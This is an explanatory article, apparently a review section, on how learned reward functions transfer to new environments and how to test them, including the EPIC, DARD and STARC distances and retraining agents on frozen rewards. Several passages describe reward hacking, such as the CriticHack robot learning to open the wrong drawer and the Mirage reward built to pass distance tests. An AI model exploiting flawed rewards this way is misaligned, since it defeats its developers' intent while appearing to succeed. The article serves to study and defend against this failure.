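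Baur and colleagues then changed the dynamics, kept the learned rewards fixed and trained new policies. They made moves on two of the grids more random, changed the proportions of the jointed arm, and added gravity and wind to Lunar Lander. Performance generally fell more slowly with the combined reward than with a copied policy or with rewards learned from most single kinds of feedback. In Lunar Lander, a reward learned from demonstrations alone also transferred well.

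The learner could produce good policies without finding the true reward. On the grid with a cliff, the combined reward led to a perfect score of 100, but its distance from the true reward was still 0.48 on a measure that ignores scaling and potential shaping, where zero means a match.

They also tested wrong assumptions about the people giving feedback. For example, the learner assumed that judges were reliable when they were actually choosing almost at random.

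| Feedback that the learner misjudged | That feedback alone, before and after | All four kinds, after |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59.2 → 46.9 | 90.3 |
| Demonstrations | 80.4 → 15.0 | 38.1 |
| Ratings | 41.1 → 29.6 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 84.1 → 29.0 | 100.0 |
| All four at once | | 43.2 |

These scores are for the grid with a cliff, where the combined reward originally scored 100. Good feedback of other kinds made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. This is encouraging, though the errors were mostly mistakes about how noisy or strict people are. Better evidence from one source can outweigh random noise from another, but a shared bias, such as every judge overlooking spills, would be harder to correct. The experiments didn't test a shared bias, and they used only simulated feedback.

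### Do broad data and larger models solve the problem?

There is reasonable evidence that using larger models and combining collections of comparisons both help. Malik and colleagues found that larger reward models scored higher on RewardBench 2, and that training on two collections beat training on either one, whichever language model they started from. Le and colleagues found that, after training on HelpSteer3, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar collections than one with 1 billion. Knowledge from pretraining seems to be part of the reason. When they trained the larger Llama on a smaller model's labels and penalised it for drifting from its pretrained internal representations, its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose from 54.4% to 61.2%.

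The gains aren't reliable, however. With Qwen models, going from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 75.7% to 79.2% but lowered it on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 58.4%. The penalty for drifting didn't help there either. In Zhou and Li's tests of taste, a model with 235 billion parameters picked the right answer 49.3% of the time, compared with 49.2% for one with 8 billion. The larger model was also less consistent. It ranked the four answers in the same order for three phrasings of a request 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the smaller model, which was trained specifically as a reward model.

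Training on several subjects has also had mixed results. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a judge trained in three domains scored 61.0% on ordinary chat, up from 59.4% before training. Compared with a judge trained on all three domains at once, it scored 5 points higher on one creative writing test and nearly 3 points lower on another.

More data also can't resolve disagreements between people. If some users want short answers and others want long ones, a million more comparisons will give a very precise estimate of the average preference without serving either group. The reward model needs information about who is asking, or users have to state what they want in the request.

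Some developers now put more of the reward in writing. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 replaces single-number reward models with a judge that follows a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and the judge for Kimi K3 writes its own rubric before comparing answers. A rubric serves much the same purpose as the list of features in inverse reinforcement learning. A rubric is easier to inspect than a neural network, and a developer can change it for a new use, but it can leave out something that matters.

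Another option is to separate facts from preferences. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that when goals may change, it is often better to train a model to predict outcomes accurately and apply preferences afterwards. For the household robot, this would mean learning how likely each route is to cause a spill and letting each owner set the penalty. The argument depends on conditions about how training responds to preferences and assumes that people can apply their preferences well. Gans finds that building preferences into training can be better when detailed predictions take too much effort to use.

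## How can one test a learned reward before using it elsewhere?

Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and checking how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can mislead. The policy may behave badly because the training algorithm failed to optimise a good reward, or behave well despite a bad reward because it doesn't visit the states where the reward is wrong.

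Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. In the first building, the agent goes to A and passes the test. If A can't be reached in the next building, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

Examining how a learned reward is computed can expose mistakes. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a network on an expert's moves to predict a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block. They then used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and found that the network had learned a different rule. In an altered grid, its reward would lead the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

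### Measuring the distance between two rewards

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, compares a learned reward with the true one without training a policy. It first removes potential shaping by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The added terms use the average reward for leaving the next state, for leaving the current state, and for all moves.

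For example, suppose a grid has nine squares, the discount factor is 0.9, and the reward consists only of shaping, with a potential of 9 on one square and 0 on the others. Moving onto that square from another square earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The average reward for leaving it is −8.1, the average for leaving any other square is 0.9, and the overall average is −0.1. The adjusted reward is 8.1 − 7.29 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0, as it should be for a reward that is only shaping.

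EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which removes any difference in scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which the best policy for either reward makes a transition more often than it appears in the chosen set. The bound holds under any dynamics, provided that the set includes every transition those policies use.

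EPIC offers a guarantee for any dynamics, so it has to evaluate the reward even on impossible moves, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A neural network's output for such a move is close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative, DARD, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. To remove shaping, DARD uses only moves that a model of the environment predicts, or moves close to them. In their robot-arm task, a reward learned from comparisons led to a return of 32.8, and one fitted to reward labels led to 82.3. EPIC rated the worse reward as closer to the true one (a distance of 0.165 against 0.182), while DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 against 0.050). But DARD has no proven bound on lost reward, and Wulfe and colleagues recommend it only where the dynamics will stay much the same.

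Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also remove next-state redistribution, the other change that leaves the ranking of policies intact in a given environment. One version replaces the reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the next states that the dynamics produce, and V is the value of some fixed policy, such as moving at random. Averaging removes the redistribution and the V terms remove the shaping. The method then divides each reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* halves this distance to get its scale from 0 to 1.

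STARC's guarantee is stronger than EPIC's for a known environment. Suppose you switch from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high. The loss in true reward, as a share of the true-reward gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some such switch, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the distance. A distance of zero therefore means that the learned and true rewards rank policies the same way. But the constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% loss.

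### Two rewards on two floors

The slippery grid from earlier, here with nine squares, shows how the distances differ. Landing on the three squares to the right earns 1, 1 and 1 under the plain reward and 2, −1 and 2 under the lopsided one. Under both rewards, the squares on the left have the same values with the signs reversed, and the squares directly above and below earn 0.

Both rewards average zero over all the moves from any square, so EPIC's first step leaves them unchanged. Over the eight moves to neighbouring squares, the products of the two rewards add up to 6. The squared plain rewards add up to 6 and the squared lopsided rewards to 18. The correlation is 6/√(6 × 18) = 0.577, and the EPIC distance is √((1 − 0.577)/2) = 0.46.

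A robot that moves at random has a value of zero everywhere, so STARC depends only on the average reward for each action. The two rewards have identical averages on the slippery floor and opposite averages on the dry one.

| Distance | Slippery floor | Dry floor |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, over the same eight moves | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| STARC, halved | 0 | 1 |

Each STARC distance is correct for the floor it was computed on. An engineer who computed it only on the slippery floor would get a perfect 0 for a reward that sends the robot the wrong way once the floor dries. Skalse and colleagues therefore advise using the dynamics of the environment where the robot will work. EPIC doesn't need those dynamics, but an engineer can't tell from its distance of 0.46 which floor the robot will go the wrong way on. EPIC's bound is also very loose here. With a discount factor of 0.9, it limits the loss on the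 dry floor to about 2,000, when the largest possible loss is 20.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well such distances predict lost reward, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with lost reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. STARC had an advantage because its calculation used the dynamics of the environment where the loss occurred. In a continuous robot-arm task, sampling noise raised the estimated STARC distance between two equivalent rewards from the correct value of 0 to about 0.9, out of a maximum of 2. The estimates still ranked five rewards in the expected order.

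A small distance also isn't necessary for good behaviour. Baur and colleagues' perfect-scoring reward on the cliff grid had an EPIC distance of 0.48, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.54. On the grid with a distant goal, one combination of feedback scored 82.3 at a distance of 0.380 and another scored 100 at 0.383.

All these distances require the true reward. Researchers can compute them in benchmarks where they wrote that reward themselves, but the true reward isn't available for the household owner's robot. Gleave and colleagues suggest building one careful substitute from a lot of human data, though someone must still establish how close the substitute is to the true reward. If it is within 0.05, and a new reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, then the new reward is within 0.15 of the true reward.

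### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

Many methods train a policy and a reward together, so the reward only has to correct the policy's current mistakes. A stricter test is to freeze the reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. Gleave and colleagues did this in a maze, then moved the wall and trained more new agents. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained with the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, changed maze |
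|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.03 | | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.40 | | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both adversarial rewards produced a good policy during reward learning but failed to train a new one in the *same* maze. Fu and colleagues had better results with a state-only reward in a similar maze, so the failure may be due partly to unstable training and partly to the form of the reward.

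Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat such tests. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is too high. Its EPIC distance was only 0.02 when measured on transitions from random exploration, which rarely reaches that spot. That was lower than the distance for either successful learned reward. The distance rose to 0.40 when they added an expert's transitions to the random ones.

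McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes retraining fail. They learned rewards for the simulated runner Half-Cheetah from 2,000 simulated comparisons, varying the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Training the original policy for longer improved its performance but made the new agents perform worse.

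They suspect that a well-trained policy supplies too few examples of bad behaviour. After 8 million training steps, nearly all the compared clips showed good running, so the reward was a poor guide for a new policy that could barely move. After 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad running to good.

In a second environment, a grid with two rooms, averaging five reward networks removed the problem, and every new agent did at least as well as the original policy. With a single network, almost as many new agents did substantially worse than the original policy as substantially better, and some earned close to nothing. The original policies performed about the same either way, so watching them would not have revealed the difference. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and true rewards were simple.

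Newer tests give more mixed results. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use comparisons to correct a hand-written reward. New agents trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. Much longer training improved the pandemic policy but made the glucose policy worse, so the corrected glucose reward is still wrong somewhere. As a practical measure, the researchers advise training a new agent for as many steps as they used when correcting the reward.

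*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a less demanding test, which freezes the reward early but keeps training the same policy. The policy performed as well as one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, but its performance collapsed in one. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) reuses a learned reward in Lunar Lander after adding wind, and reports generally good landings with some failures.

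### When does a low error mean little lost reward?

Error on held-out data is easier to measure than a new agent's performance, but low error is weaker evidence. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that a reward with low prediction error can lead to a large loss once an agent optimises it. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation moves the policy towards cases where the learned reward is too high, including cases rare or absent in the data.

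A short calculation shows when low error is enough. Let ε be the average size of the learned reward's error over the data. Suppose that neither the truly best policy nor the one trained on the learned reward ever makes a transition more than K times as often as it appears in the data. Each policy's total is then wrong by at most Kε/(1 − γ). The trained policy scores at least as well as the best policy under the learned reward, so the true reward lost is at most

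2Kε / (1 − γ).

Suppose the learned reward is 10 too high on one transition in 10,000 and correct everywhere else, so the average error ε is 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.9 and K = 2, the loss is at most 0.04. But if the robot can repeat the bad transition forever, K is 10,000 and the bound is 200. The robot could then pass up a true reward of 9.9 at every step and lose 99 in total discounted reward. A low average error therefore guarantees a small loss if the data cover every transition the policies will make and the error is small relative to how often the rarest of those transitions appears in the data.

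In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in Robometer, one of the general-purpose robot reward models. They asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but it scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

| Change after training | Opens the right drawer | Fails by opening the wrong drawer |
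|---|---|---|
| On Robometer's scores | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| On the simulator's record of success | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

On a physical robot, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, up from 8% before training. An engineer would not have noticed this problem by checking the reward model's accuracy and the rising success rate.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard formula. When training penalises departures from the starting policy, the ideal policy's outcome probabilities are the starting probabilities multiplied by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose successes score 0.6 and make up 17% of attempts, wrong-drawer attempts score 0.55 and make up 14%, and other failures score 0.1 and make up 69%. With β = 0.5, the shares become 31%, 23% and 46%. Wrong-drawer attempts become more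 common, even though they score below successes, because they score well above the other failures.

An engineer can test a learned reward before training by checking whether any bad outcome scores higher than the attempts it would replace. In a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues used this test to predict which of three layouts would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout, but not in the other two.

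### What to do when the true reward is unknown

Someone moving a learned reward to a new setting can combine these tests, using people's judgement in place of the true reward.

1. Write down a few dozen outcomes that matter in the new setting, such as a spill on the tiles or a dry trip over the mat, and check that the reward orders them sensibly. This catches mistakes the engineer can think of, and misses the rest.
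2. Learn several rewards using different methods or data, and measure the distances between them with the new dynamics. Ask the owner about the cases where they disagree. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. But rewards that share a fault, such as a missing "coffee spilled" feature, will agree with each other and still be wrong.
3. Freeze the reward and train several new agents in the original environment, some for much longer than before. This detects a reward that worked only alongside its original policy. The reward that penalises touching the rug would pass, because it is wrong only about other houses.
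4. Change the dynamics in a simulator, train new agents again and have people watch them. With the flat mat down, the owner would see the robot still taking the long way round. This detects failures only under the changes someone tries, and only if the people watching can recognise bad behaviour.
5. Before training in the new setting, let the starting policy attempt the task there, sort the attempts by outcome and compare their scores. A bad outcome that scores above the attempts it could replace will probably become more common. An outcome that hasn't happened yet won't appear in the comparison, so the engineer should train briefly, sort a fresh batch of attempts and repeat.
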